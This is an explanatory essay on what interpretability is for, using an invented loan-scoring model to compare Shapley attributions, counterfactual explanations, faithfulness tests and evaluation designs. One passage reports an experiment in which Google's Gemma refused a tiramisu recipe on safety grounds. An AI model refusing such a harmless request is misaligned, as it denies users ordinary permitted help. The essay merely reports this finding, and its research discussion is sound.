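# What interpretability is for: predicting a model, trusting it, debugging it and explaining its decisions

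## What it means to explain a model, and the reasons people give for wanting it

Interpretability is the degree to which a given person can understand how a model produces its outputs. A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into an output. For example, a credit model turns facts about an applicant into a score, and a language model turns text into a prediction of the words that follow. Engineers usually create this function by running a learning algorithm, which adjusts the function's numbers until its outputs fit a set of past examples. The finished function may contain a dozen numbers or many billions. Inputs that are meaningful to people are called input factors, or "features" in the technical literature. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, counts annual income and postal code as input factors, but not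 the pixels of an image.

A black box is a model whose workings a person cannot follow. *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020) gives two causes: the function is too complex for a human mind, or its owner keeps it secret. Disclosure is enough to make a secret three-line formula understandable, but not a network with a billion parameters. An explanation is whatever someone gives a person to make a model, or one of its outputs, understandable.

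Researchers have never agreed on one definition of interpretability, partly because the people who ask for it want different things. Some want to predict what a model will do. Others want to know when to rely on it, to find and fix its faults, or to learn why a decision went against them.

### A small loan model

An invented credit model, small enough to check by hand, shows how the kinds of explanation differ. Its three inputs are yearly income in thousands of euros, years in the current job, and debt ratio in percent.

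Score = 300 + 4 × income + 10 × years in job − 3 × debt ratio

The model subtracts another 50 points if the debt ratio is above 35% and the applicant has been in their job for less than 3 years. The lender approves any application that scores at least 330.

Ana earns 30,000 euros, has spent two years in her job and has a debt ratio of 40%. Her score is 300 + 120 + 20 − 120 − 50 = 270, and the lender refuses her. A typical applicant, with an income of 40,000 euros, five years in the job and a debt ratio of 30%, scores 300 + 160 + 50 − 90 = 420.

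The 50-point penalty is what statisticians call an interaction, because the number of points lost for a short time in the job depends on how much the applicant owes. Without the penalty, there would be little to argue about, since every factor would count separately.

### Four kinds of explanation

The simplest explanation is a model simple enough to read. Marcinkevičs and Vogt describe several types of such models. A falling rule list is a series of if-then rules that the user applies in order, with the predicted risk decreasing down the list. A risk score adds up whole-number points for a handful of factors, and a generalised additive model is a sum of curves, one per factor. The loan model is readable in this way, and some real models are too, to a degree. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reports that the credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic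 regression, a simple statistical formula, citing interpretability as a reason.

Any of these forms can become too large to understand. Lipton points out that a formula with a great many terms, or an unwieldy list of rules, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Leblanc also observes that even when a model is readable, people can't see directly from it how important each factor is relative to the others, or which changes would reverse a decision. Ana could have the whole formula in front of her and still have to work out which factor counted most against her.

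People usually explain a black box post hoc, by applying a separate method to the existing model. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes one type of post hoc explanation, feature attribution, as extremely popular. Feature attribution gives each input factor a share of the responsibility for one output. LIME, a well-known method, fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around a single case and uses that model's coefficients as the shares. Very close to Ana's case, LIME would return the slopes in the formula, 4, 10 and −3. It would not show the penalty, because the penalty stays at 50 points as long as her debt ratio is above 35% and her time in the job is under three years.

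In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo address the adverse action notice, the statement of reasons that a US lender must give when it refuses credit. They reject LIME for this purpose for a related reason. A straight-line fit around the refused applicant can break down when the approved applicants are far away. Instead, they choose a reference applicant whom the lender would approve, take the difference between that applicant's score and the refused applicant's, and divide it among the factors.

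Between Ana and the typical applicant the difference is −150. To divide it, start from the typical applicant, swap in Ana's values one factor at a time, and note how far the score moves at each swap. The answer depends on the order, so the method runs through all six possible orders and takes the average. The averages are Shapley values, after a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the version with a single reference case Baseline Shapley. For a factor *i* it is

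$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\Bigl[f\bigl(x_{S \cup \{i\}};\, x'_{N \setminus (S \cup \{i\})}\bigr) - f\bigl(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where *f* is the score, *x* holds Ana's values, *x′* holds the typical applicant's, *N* is the set of factors and *S* the factors that already have Ana's values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *i*.

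| Factor | Typical applicant | Ana | Effect on its own | Share of the penalty | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousand euros) | 40 | 30 | −40 | 0 | −40 |
| Years in job | 5 | 2 | −30 | −25 | −55 |
| Debt ratio | 30% | 40% | −30 | −25 | −55 |
| Score | 420 | 270 | −100 | −50 | −150 |

Reducing income by ten thousand euros lowers the score by 40 points in every order. Averaging matters for the 50-point penalty. If years in job changes before the debt ratio, it takes off 30 points, because the debt ratio is still 30% and no penalty applies. The later change in the debt ratio then takes off its own 30 points plus the 50-point penalty. If the debt ratio changes first, the penalty is attributed to years in job instead. Each of these two factors comes after the other in three of the six orders, so each is assigned half the penalty.

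*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that the Shapley value always divides an interaction equally among the factors in it. The rationale is symmetry. The penalty applies only when a short time in the job and a high debt ratio occur together, so the penalty rule gives no reason to assign more of it to either factor. The equal split is still a convention. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) calls it less informative and instead breaks each factor's change into many small steps. If the typical applicant's values change evenly into Ana's, the debt ratio passes 35% halfway along, but years in job drop below three only after two thirds of the way. The penalty is then triggered by a change in years in job, and that factor would receive all 50 points.

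The choice of reference applicant matters more. If Ana is compared with someone who differs from her only in having three years in the job, and who therefore scores 330, the whole 60-point shortfall is attributed to years in job and none of it to income or debt. Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly use a reference with values near the maximum, but Nair and colleagues think a percentile such as the median is more reasonable. Arithmetic cannot settle which reference to use. Shares that add up to the right total explain the chosen comparison, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) stresses, but they do not show that the comparison was appropriate.

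SHAP, another version of the Shapley value, averages the model's output over cases that share the known factors instead of using a single reference applicant. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Sundararajan and Najmi found that averaging this way over the training data can attribute part of the output to factors the model never uses. Their linear model of diabetes progression ignored seven of its ten factors, but the ignored factors still received non-zero attributions. A lender could therefore use Shapley values to give Ana two different explanations of the same refusal.

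A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it for people on the receiving end of automated decisions. Their first example is a refused borrower with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000, and Ana's case gives the same figures in euros:

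- With an income of 45,000 euros and nothing else changed, she scores 330.
- With three years in the job she also scores 330, since the extra year adds 10 points and cancels the penalty.
- With a debt ratio of 35% she scores 335: 15 points from the lower debt and 50 from the penalty.

Anyone who can submit trial inputs can find such counterfactuals without seeing the formula, which makes them attractive to a lender with trade secrets. Wachter and colleagues regard the smallest change as the ideal, but finding it requires a measure of distance, and no neutral measure can weigh 15,000 euros against a year of waiting. They recommend giving people several counterfactuals. An attribution provides different information. Ana can't tell from a share of −55 for debt that five percentage points less would have been enough.

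Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network, a model made of layers of simple connected units, by identifying the internal features and computations that produce its behaviour. Researchers typically test these explanations by intervening on the network. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) count an explanation as faithful if changing the components it names alters the target computation as predicted and leaves unrelated behaviour intact. Suppose a network had learned the loan rule from past decisions. An analyst might find a unit that becomes active only for applicants with high debt and a short time in the job, switch it off, and check that Ana's score rises by 50 while the typical applicant's stays at 420. Claims about real networks are often vaguer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues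 that the question "What does this head do?", asked about one component of a language model, doesn't specify what is being investigated. Most of the methods also need direct access to the network's internals, which the owners of the most powerful models rarely give to outsiders.

### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually did. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers often confuse the two, and that this is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. In that case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible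 outcome. Similarly, if the lender told Ana that her income was the main problem, she would probably believe it. But compared with the typical applicant, her income counted against her less than her debts did, and less than her two years in the job.

People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg reason that anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Such an explanation would help someone who only has to decide whether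 to follow the model's advice, but it would mislead a developer looking for a fault.

Complete faithfulness is too much to ask of a post hoc method, because an explanation that reproduced everything the model computes would be the model itself. Leblanc takes this argument from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who prefers readable models for that reason. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that claims that a model is readable by design also need checking. They want researchers to measure faithfulness by degrees and so be able to say when a method is faithful enough for a particular task or type of input.

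Language models have made the problem more pressing because they can produce fluent explanations of their own answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes these self-explanations as plausible by default because of how developers train the models, and finds that most evaluations also measure plausibility. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Researchers must rely on indirect tests, whose results can vary by task and model.

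### What people hope to get from interpretability

Lipton looked at the reasons researchers gave for wanting interpretable models and concluded that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas. He complained that many papers called a model interpretable without saying in what sense. The standard scores for a model are calculated only from its predictions and the right answers. He reasoned that everyone who also asks for an interpretation must therefore care about something those scores leave out, and he listed five such aims.

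- Trust may mean confidence that a model performs well, in which case accuracy figures would do. It may also mean readiness to hand over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong, and whether a human would have got them right.
- Causality is the hope that associations in a model will suggest causes for scientists to test, as with smoking and lung cancer. The model itself guarantees only the association.
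- Transferability is performance under changed conditions. One model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively; using it to decide who gets treatment would have removed the very care that kept them safe.
- Informativeness is help for a human decision-maker beyond the bare output. A diagnostic model might point a doctor to similar past cases.
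- Fair and ethical decision-making covers the worry that a model may discriminate, on which an accuracy figure gives little assurance.

The properties that supposedly make a model interpretable are just as varied. Some belong to transparency, a grasp of how the model works, which Lipton divides into three forms: a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, each part has an intuitive meaning, or the training procedure is well understood. He calls the first form simulatability, a word that has since come to mean how well a person can work out the model's output for a given input. Other properties belong to post hoc explanation, such as a verbal account or a comparison with similar cases. The properties do not correspond one to one with the aims. A doctor could find similar cases informative while the model stays opaque, and a readable formula may rest on associations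 that fail in a new hospital. Lipton recommends that anyone who claims interpretability say which sense they mean and, for a post hoc method, show evidence that it achieves its stated objective.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argued that explanations are needed when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete, so that nobody can fully specify what the model should achieve or check whether it does. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the error in an uncertain estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, but they can't quantify a requirement they were unable to write down.

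Doshi-Velez and Kim illustrate the gap with five situations. A scientist wants knowledge, which has no complete formal definition. A safety engineer cannot list every way in which a complex system might fail. A lender wants a fair model, but its idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode, and some biases come to light only afterwards. A clinic may train a system to control cholesterol when the real goal also depends on whether patients keep taking the treatment. Two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict in ways nobody has worked out in advance. They see no need for explanation where errors have no serious consequences or where long use has tested a system thoroughly, and give postal-code sorting as an example.

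The argument gives a reason to want an explanation of the loan model even if it predicted repayment well, but it does not guarantee that the explanation will close the gap. Leblanc argues, for example, that a harmless-looking factor may carry information about a protected one, and that a person who can see exactly how a model uses that factor still cannot certify the model as fair without statistical tests. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves say only that explanations are one way to make the effects of such gaps visible.

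### Four purposes and four tests

If interpretability covers several aims, a single score for it makes little sense. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) says that the appropriate type of description depends on whether a person wants to describe, predict or control a system. Orgad and colleagues would judge interpretability research by how it changes people's decisions, and they report growing concern that much of the field has had no practical effect. Each of the four purposes therefore needs its own test, which specifies who is using the interpretation and for what task.

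| Purpose | Person | Job | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | Anyone who must anticipate its behaviour, such as an auditor | Work out the output for a new input | Do the person's forecasts match the model's outputs? |
| Relying on it | A user who receives its advice, such as a loan officer or a doctor | Decide, case by case, whether to follow the advice | Does the user follow it when it is right and override it when it is wrong (appropriate reliance)? |
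| Debugging it | A developer | Find a fault and repair it | Does the fault disappear without new ones appearing? |
| Explaining a decision | The person whom the decision affects | Understand it, contest it, or change the next one | Can the person spot a mistake, or get a different result by acting on the explanation? |

An explanation that suits one row can fail in another. For example, a reader might use Ana's attributions to predict the score of an applicant with the same income and job but a typical debt ratio of 30%. If the reader treats the attributions as fixed amounts, they would expect this applicant to regain 55 points, reach 325 and miss the threshold. The formula gives the applicant 350 and an approval, because the lower debt ratio removes the entire penalty. Experiments on prediction test for this kind of mistake.

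A loan officer has to decide whether 270 is a fair picture of Ana. If she left a job of fifteen years for a better one, the officer has reason to discount the penalty for her short time in the new job, provided that the explanation shows the penalty. The attribution doesn't show it separately, because it is included in two larger numbers. A developer would pay more attention to the rule's threshold. For an applicant with under three years in the job, a rise in the debt ratio from 35% to 36% lowers the score by 53 points. Only repayment records can show whether that drop reflects real risk or a carelessly chosen threshold.

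Ana needs to know whether the lender has her facts right and what would change its decision. Wachter and colleagues had both needs in mind. Her three counterfactuals directly show what would change the decision, and they may also help her check the facts. If she has been in her job for three years but the lender recorded the wrong starting date, being told that three years would have been enough gives her grounds to contest the refusal.

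## Deciding who the explanation is for and in whose terms

The loan officer, the developer and Ana need different things from the same formula. Many researchers conclude that no all-purpose definition of interpretability is possible, and some add that interpretability is therefore subjective. The case for the first claim is much stronger.

### Different constraints for different domains

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that interpretability is specific to a domain, so it cannot have a single definition. In her account, designers usually make a model interpretable by restricting its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the field. For tables of meaningful facts, such as loan applications, they often make the model sparse, meaning that it uses few factors. Rudin says this helps because people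 can handle only seven items at once, give or take two.

The same limit makes little sense for photographs. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, ask whether anyone would call an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. They prefer neural networks that compare a new image with known cases, or that keep concepts separate internally so that a person can look at the intermediate steps.

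In simplified notation, they describe the general problem as a search for the model *f* that does best on

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \bigl[\, L(f) + C \cdot P(f) \,\bigr] \quad \text{such that } f \text{ satisfies } K$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of models under consideration, *L* is the average loss, or error, on past cases, *P* is a penalty for being hard to interpret and *K* is a constraint. The penalty is a soft requirement, which the learning algorithm may violate if it gains enough accuracy by doing so. The constraint is a hard one, and any model that breaks it is excluded. The number *C* sets how much accuracy the designers will give up for a lower penalty.

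Suppose the lender adds a penalty of *C* for each term in the formula. The loan model has four terms: income, years in job, debt ratio and the 50-point rule. Suppose also that the average loss is 0.20 with the rule and 0.21 without it (invented figures). The totals are then 0.20 + 4*C* and 0.21 + 3*C*, so the algorithm keeps the rule only when *C* is below 0.01.

A model can satisfy one hard constraint and violate another. The loan model satisfies monotonicity, a constraint Rudin mentions, because its score never falls as income or years in the job rise, and never rises with debt. Another constraint, additivity, requires every factor to count separately. The 50-point rule violates it, so a lender who insisted on additivity would have to drop the rule, however well it predicted repayment.

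Rudin and colleagues admit that a model found in this way may still not be interpretable enough to use, and that designers may need several rounds with domain experts to find the right definition of interpretability. They think trying to list every interpretability measure would be as futile as trying to list every performance measure. Engineers measure performance by different statistics in different tasks, but they still agree roughly on what performance is. Rudin and colleagues likewise define an interpretable model in general terms as one that obeys domain-specific constraints so that people can understand it more easily. Credit formulas and image classifiers therefore can't be judged by a single measure of interpretability, though their measures can still share a purpose.

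### What depends on the receiver

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes an element to be something like a step in the processing, and calls it relevant if the person can cite it to explain another step or the output. On this definition, opacity is always relative to a person, so a system can be opaque to one person and not to another even within the same domain.

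Zednik's example is also a loan system. A bank teller has to know what kind of value goes into each field and which output to pass on. A software engineer has to find and change the variables that turn the inputs into the output. Zednik considers explanations in terms of hardware, mathematics or goals equally legitimate, but doubts that they are equally useful to any one person. To match explanations to people, he adapts a scheme David Marr devised for studying vision. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) summarises Marr's scheme as distinguishing the problem a system solves, the representation and algorithm it uses, and the hardware that carries them out.

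Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, sort people by their goals instead of their jobs. People affected by a system can usually change only the inputs, so they need to know which changes to the input would have changed the output. They don't need to know the algorithm. Someone can know that a program computes *x*² − *y*² without knowing whether it squares the two numbers first or multiplies *x* + *y* by *x* − *y*. Users need to know what the system is meant to do and under what conditions it does that well. Engineers, who want to change the system, need to know the internal causal process, which Zhou and Danks think existing methods can almost never provide for deep networks.

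Ana's three counterfactuals are the kind of explanation that Zhou and Danks recommend for affected people. The loan officer would gain more from learning, for example, that the lender had never tested the score on self-employed applicants. Zhou and Danks point out that only engineers need the details that companies want to keep secret, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to tell Ana nothing.

Even when we know a person's goal, we still have to choose which of many relevant facts to mention. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications, drawing on philosophy and psychology, about how people explain things to each other, and found that their explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why an event happened wants to know why it happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the foil. If a program labels a picture as a spider and the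 user expected a beetle, the relevant fact is that the animal has eight legs, while a beetle has six. If the label is "fly" instead, the number of legs doesn't explain it, because flies and beetles both have six. The answer would then be that, in Miller's simplified table of species, a fly has five eyes and a beetle has two.

*Explainable AI* (2017) says this helps designers, because answering a contrastive question requires only the difference between two cases, not every cause of the outcome. But someone has to choose the foil, and in a Shapley calculation, where the foil is the reference applicant, the lender normally does. If Ana wants to know why the lender refused her but approved a colleague who differs from her only in having an extra year in the job, comparing her with the typical applicant doesn't answer her question.

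Miller also found that people rarely expect an explanation to give all the causes of an event, and tend to pick one or two that are unusual. The space shuttle Challenger could not have exploded in 1986 without oxygen in the atmosphere, but people cite the faulty seals, because oxygen is present at every launch. Speakers also fit their explanations to what they think the listener already believes. Finally, people want causes more than statistics. A student who asks why they got 50% on an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most of the class got about the same.

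Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives the most weight to the person receiving the explanation. Philosophers of science have traditionally required an explanation to be true. Páez believes that black-box models cannot meet this requirement in most cases, because nobody can trace a particular decision through the network. He would therefore aim for understanding, which can rest partly on falsehoods, as when scientists learn from idealised models. He also wants designers to start from the background and interests of the people they serve, since doctors and parole officers can't be expected to become computer scientists.

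His premise is open to doubt. One of his reasons is that developers introduce randomness during training, but that doesn't prevent anyone from describing what the finished network computes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are also trying to trace decisions through networks. And an explanation can be true without being complete. For example, "Three years in your job would have been enough" is true of Ana's refusal even if it leaves out other facts about the decision.

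### Three senses of "subjective"

Leblanc agrees with Rudin that interpretability is domain-specific, and also calls it "human-based and therefore [...] subjective". That inference is hasty, because "subjective" could mean that interpretability depends on what the receiver already knows, that it depends on what the receiver likes, or that the truth of an explanation varies from one receiver to another.

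The claim that interpretability depends on the audience's knowledge is well supported. Zednik builds it into his definition, and Doshi-Velez and Kim expect expertise to affect how people group information. A clinician, for example, may think of autism and ADHD together as developmental conditions, and may prefer a larger model that confirms familiar facts to a smaller, more opaque one. Interpretability can still be measured objectively, just as an optician can measure whether someone can read small print even though the result depends on that person's eyesight.

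People's preferences also affect which explanations they accept. Miller describes experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who gave people a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several at once. Without information about how common the diseases were, participants chose the single disease. When Lombrozo supplied figures that made the combination more likely, this preference weakened, but people chose the combination only when it was much more likely. Such results are useful to designers who want people to accept an explanation, but they are no reason to think that the explanation people prefer is better, since in these experiments it was often the less probable one.

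Zhou and Danks care whether a person has the understanding that the person's goals require, and they explicitly exclude the feeling of having understood. They therefore criticise evaluations that only ask people how well they understood. Miller is less strict. He calls truth a necessary condition for a good explanation, but in a footnote he extends "truth" to whatever the receiver considers likely. An explanation could then pass because it agreed with the receiver's mistaken beliefs.

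Zhou and Danks argue that false statements can sometimes make a system more intelligible, mainly when they are simplifications. Kulesza and colleagues' study of song recommendations, which Miller reports, offers some experimental support. Participants understood the system best when explanations were both correct and complete, but completeness helped more than correctness. Complete explanations with errors also reduced trust.

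The statement "each extra percentage point of debt lowers the score by three points" is false as a general description of the loan model because it leaves out the 50-point rule. An applicant with ten years in the job can still rely on it, since the rule will never apply to them. But Ana would conclude from it that cutting her debt ratio to 35% would bring her score to 285 and get her refused again, when she would actually score 335 and get the loan. The statement's accuracy depends only on the formula, but how much inaccuracy is tolerable depends on the person using it. Zhou and Danks require that the errors concern situations the user never meets, and nobody can check that without knowing what the model really does.

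The arguments therefore support the view that a good explanation depends on the receiver's knowledge and goals, but not the view that the receiver's approval makes an explanation good or true. Even writers who put the receiver first are uneasy about the second view. Páez rejects some earlier audience-centred theories of explanation because he thinks they lack any objectivity. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) also favours a theory that takes the audience into account, but asks how to make one "reasonably non-subjective".

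### Judging faithfulness without asking for approval

Jacovi and Goldberg rule out measuring an explanation's faithfulness by human ratings or by comparison with answers that people have written in advance. Suppose a credit expert marks debt as the factor that ought to matter, but the model relied on postal code. An explanation that correctly named postal code would then score worse than one that falsely named debt. The expert's answer describes only what the model should have done, and researchers need explanations of a model's mistakes as much as of its successes.

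Erasure tests avoid this problem because they don't depend on whether anyone finds the explanation convincing. Researchers remove the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest and check that the decision changes, or remove the lowest-ranked parts and check that it doesn't. For Ana, removing a factor can mean resetting it to the typical applicant's value. Her attributions were −55 for debt, −55 for years in job and −40 for income. Resetting either debt or years in job raises her score to 350, which gets her approved, while resetting income raises it only to 310, so the ranking passes the test.

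The test assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg identify but don't endorse. In the loan model, debt and years in job don't contribute independently. Resetting either one gains 80 points, but resetting both gains only 110, because each reset removes the same 50-point penalty.

Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests also rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Rudin gives a reason to doubt this. In the reoffending data she has worked with, age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an explanatory model could reproduce most of a black box's forecasts by using race, even if the black box used only age and criminal history. A good match between their predictions would not show that the explanation was faithful.

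People can still take part in these tests. Researchers can give someone an input and an explanation, ask what the model will output, and compare the answer with the real output. The score then depends on whether the prediction was right, not on the person's opinion of the explanation. But many accurate statements could pass a test of faithfulness, and to choose the one Ana should receive, the lender has to know what she wants to do with it.

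### Whether existing words are enough

A faithful explanation is useless to someone who lacks the concepts to understand it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and conclude that people need new words for machine concepts. One of their examples is move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, and people still don't understand the general idea behind it. People can learn some unfamiliar machine concepts, since other researchers have extracted them from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

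New words would also guard against wishful thinking. Researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think a made-up name would have reminded people that the unit probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways we haven't yet discovered.

To show how this might work, they add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. They do this with pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Their experiments use Google's Gemma model:

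- When they asked for responses of a specified length, several hundred words long, Gemma never complied on the test instructions. With a trained replacement for the word "ensure", it complied much more often.
- Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right one within ten attempts 69% of the time. Gemma kept guessing 5 or 7, and its chance was only about 20% even after 100 attempts. A trained word for "diverse" raised it substantially.
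- They trained a word for responses that Gemma itself rated highly. Responses that were "extremely" good in this sense got an average of 3.8 out of 5 from Gemma, against 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. Asked for a tiramisu recipe of the latter kind, Gemma refused on safety grounds.

The length and diversity experiments teach a human idea to the model, so they are evidence of control more than of understanding. Only the last experiment teaches people an idea from the model, and the researchers still described what they had learned in ordinary English, saying that the highly rated answer was effusive and used rich language.

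Hewitt and colleagues respond to several opposing views. They doubt that larger models will come to share human concepts, and argue that superhuman systems are more likely to widen the gap. They also doubt that a complete map of a network's internal parts would be enough to understand it, because biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system and still do not understand it in any meaningful sense.

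The most damaging objection is that existing words suffice if people use enough of them. Hewitt and colleagues concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, but reply that the description could be long and awkward, like talking about houses without the word "house". That is a good argument for new words, but it is a weaker claim than the one in their title. They also cite work that found traces of human concepts, such as king safety, in chess programs, so the mismatch between human and machine concepts is only partial.

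A new word can help even with the loan model. If the lender called the combination of high debt and a short time in the job "thin cover", it could tell Ana that thin cover had lowered her score by 50 points. This works because the term has a one-line definition in words she already knows. It is unclear how many of the concepts in a large network can be defined this way. Learning a vocabulary also takes effort, which may be worthwhile for a grandmaster or an engineer, but hardly for someone who will receive a single letter from a bank. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a new word must refer to something the learner can grasp. They also say that new words do not solve the problem of faithfulness, and they judge a word by whether it helps people communicate something useful.

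### Choosing a test

An explanation's usefulness has to be tested separately. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three levels of testing, which differ in who takes part and how realistic the task is.

| Level | What researchers do | Cost | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Have experts or other intended users do the real task, or part of it | Highest: scarce participants, long and careful studies | The claim concerns a particular application |
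| Human-grounded | Have lay people do a simplified task | Moderate: participants are cheaper and easier to find | The claim concerns explanations in general |
| Functionally grounded | Measure a formal property, such as the number of rules, without participants | Lowest | Earlier human studies support the measure, the method is immature, or human studies would be unethical |

A lender that wants to send counterfactuals to refused applicants could test them realistically by sending them and recording how many people find an error or later get a loan, though that could take months. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that researchers should compare the results with those of explanations written by people for the same purpose. A cheaper study would show volunteers some invented applicants and ask what each would have to change. The cheapest test would be for a programmer to count how many factors each counterfactual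 changes, on the theory that fewer is better.

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that tests on real applications are rare in language research because they take so much time. It also uses "functionally grounded" for tests of how well an explanation reflects the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim's category is broader because it includes measures such as sparsity, on which a short but entirely unfaithful explanation can score well.

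Tests at the same level can also measure different things. Doshi-Velez and Kim's simplified tasks include asking people which of two explanations is better, what the model will output, and what would have to change to produce a different output. The first task measures plausibility. Researchers can check answers to the other two against the model.

Their main advice on choosing a test is to match it to the claim. A lender that says its letters help refused applicants has to test them on refused applicants. A researcher who claims only that people follow counterfactuals more easily than attributions can test that on volunteers. A faster algorithm for finding short rule lists needs no new human study, provided earlier studies have shown that people understand shorter lists better.

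A simplified task should also keep the features of the real one that affect what people need from an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest features such as the time available, the user's expertise, and whether the user wants to understand one decision or the whole model. A nurse at a bedside may have seconds, while a scientist can spend days on a model's output. An experiment that gives volunteers unlimited time therefore provides little evidence about whether an explanation would help the nurse.

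Simpler tests can't show on their own whether they predict the results of studies in real applications. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and the measured success of each method in the cells. Researchers could use patterns in the table to predict which methods would suit a new task. Each cell would require a study in a real application, so Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest first testing guesses about the patterns in simplified experiments.

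## Testing whether a person can predict the model

Researchers who ask volunteers to predict a model's output assume that a person understands a model when they can work out its output for any input. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) supports this assumption by arguing that people find a linear formula interpretable because they can picture how it works and use that picture to predict its output. If so, prediction can also test whether people understand more complex models.

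In a forward simulation task, a person sees a new input and predicts the model's output, such as what the lender will decide about an applicant. In a counterfactual simulation task, the person sees an input and the model's output for it, then predicts what the output would be after a stated change to the input. For example, the person might learn that the lender refused Ana and then predict what it would have decided if her debt ratio had been 33%. Researchers can use counterfactual simulation tasks to test any kind of explanation, including attributions, and not just counterfactual explanations.

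Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a harder counterfactual task, in which people must find a change to the input that produces a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead told people the change and asked them to predict the output, which is easier to do on a large scale. Some later studies went back to the harder version, so scores for "counterfactual simulation" are not always comparable.

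### Predicting the decision on Ben

Ben applies to the same lender as Ana. He has the same income of 30,000 euros and debt ratio of 40%, but he has been in his job for three years instead of two. Suppose a loan officer has never seen the formula and knows only that Ana scored 270, that approval requires 330, and that her attribution for years in job was −55. The attribution compares her two years with the typical applicant's five. If the officer assumes that each year adds the same number of points, they will divide 55 by three to get about 18 points a year, and predict that Ben will score about 288 and be refused.

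The model gives Ben 300 + 120 + 30 − 120 = 330 and approves him, because his third year also cancels the 50-point penalty.

Ana's counterfactual explanation, that three years in the job would have brought her to 330, predicts Ben's result correctly. But this is weak evidence that the officer understands the model, since Ben's application is exactly the case the counterfactual describes and the officer only has to read off the answer. Applicants whom neither explanation describes make a fairer test:

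| Applicant | Forecast from Ana's attributions | Forecast from her counterfactuals | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben: 30,000 euros, 3 years, 40% debt | 288, refused | Approved | 330, approved |
| 30,000 euros, 4 years, 40% debt | 307, refused | Approved | 340, approved |
| 42,000 euros, 2 years, 36% debt | 340, approved | Refused | 330, approved |

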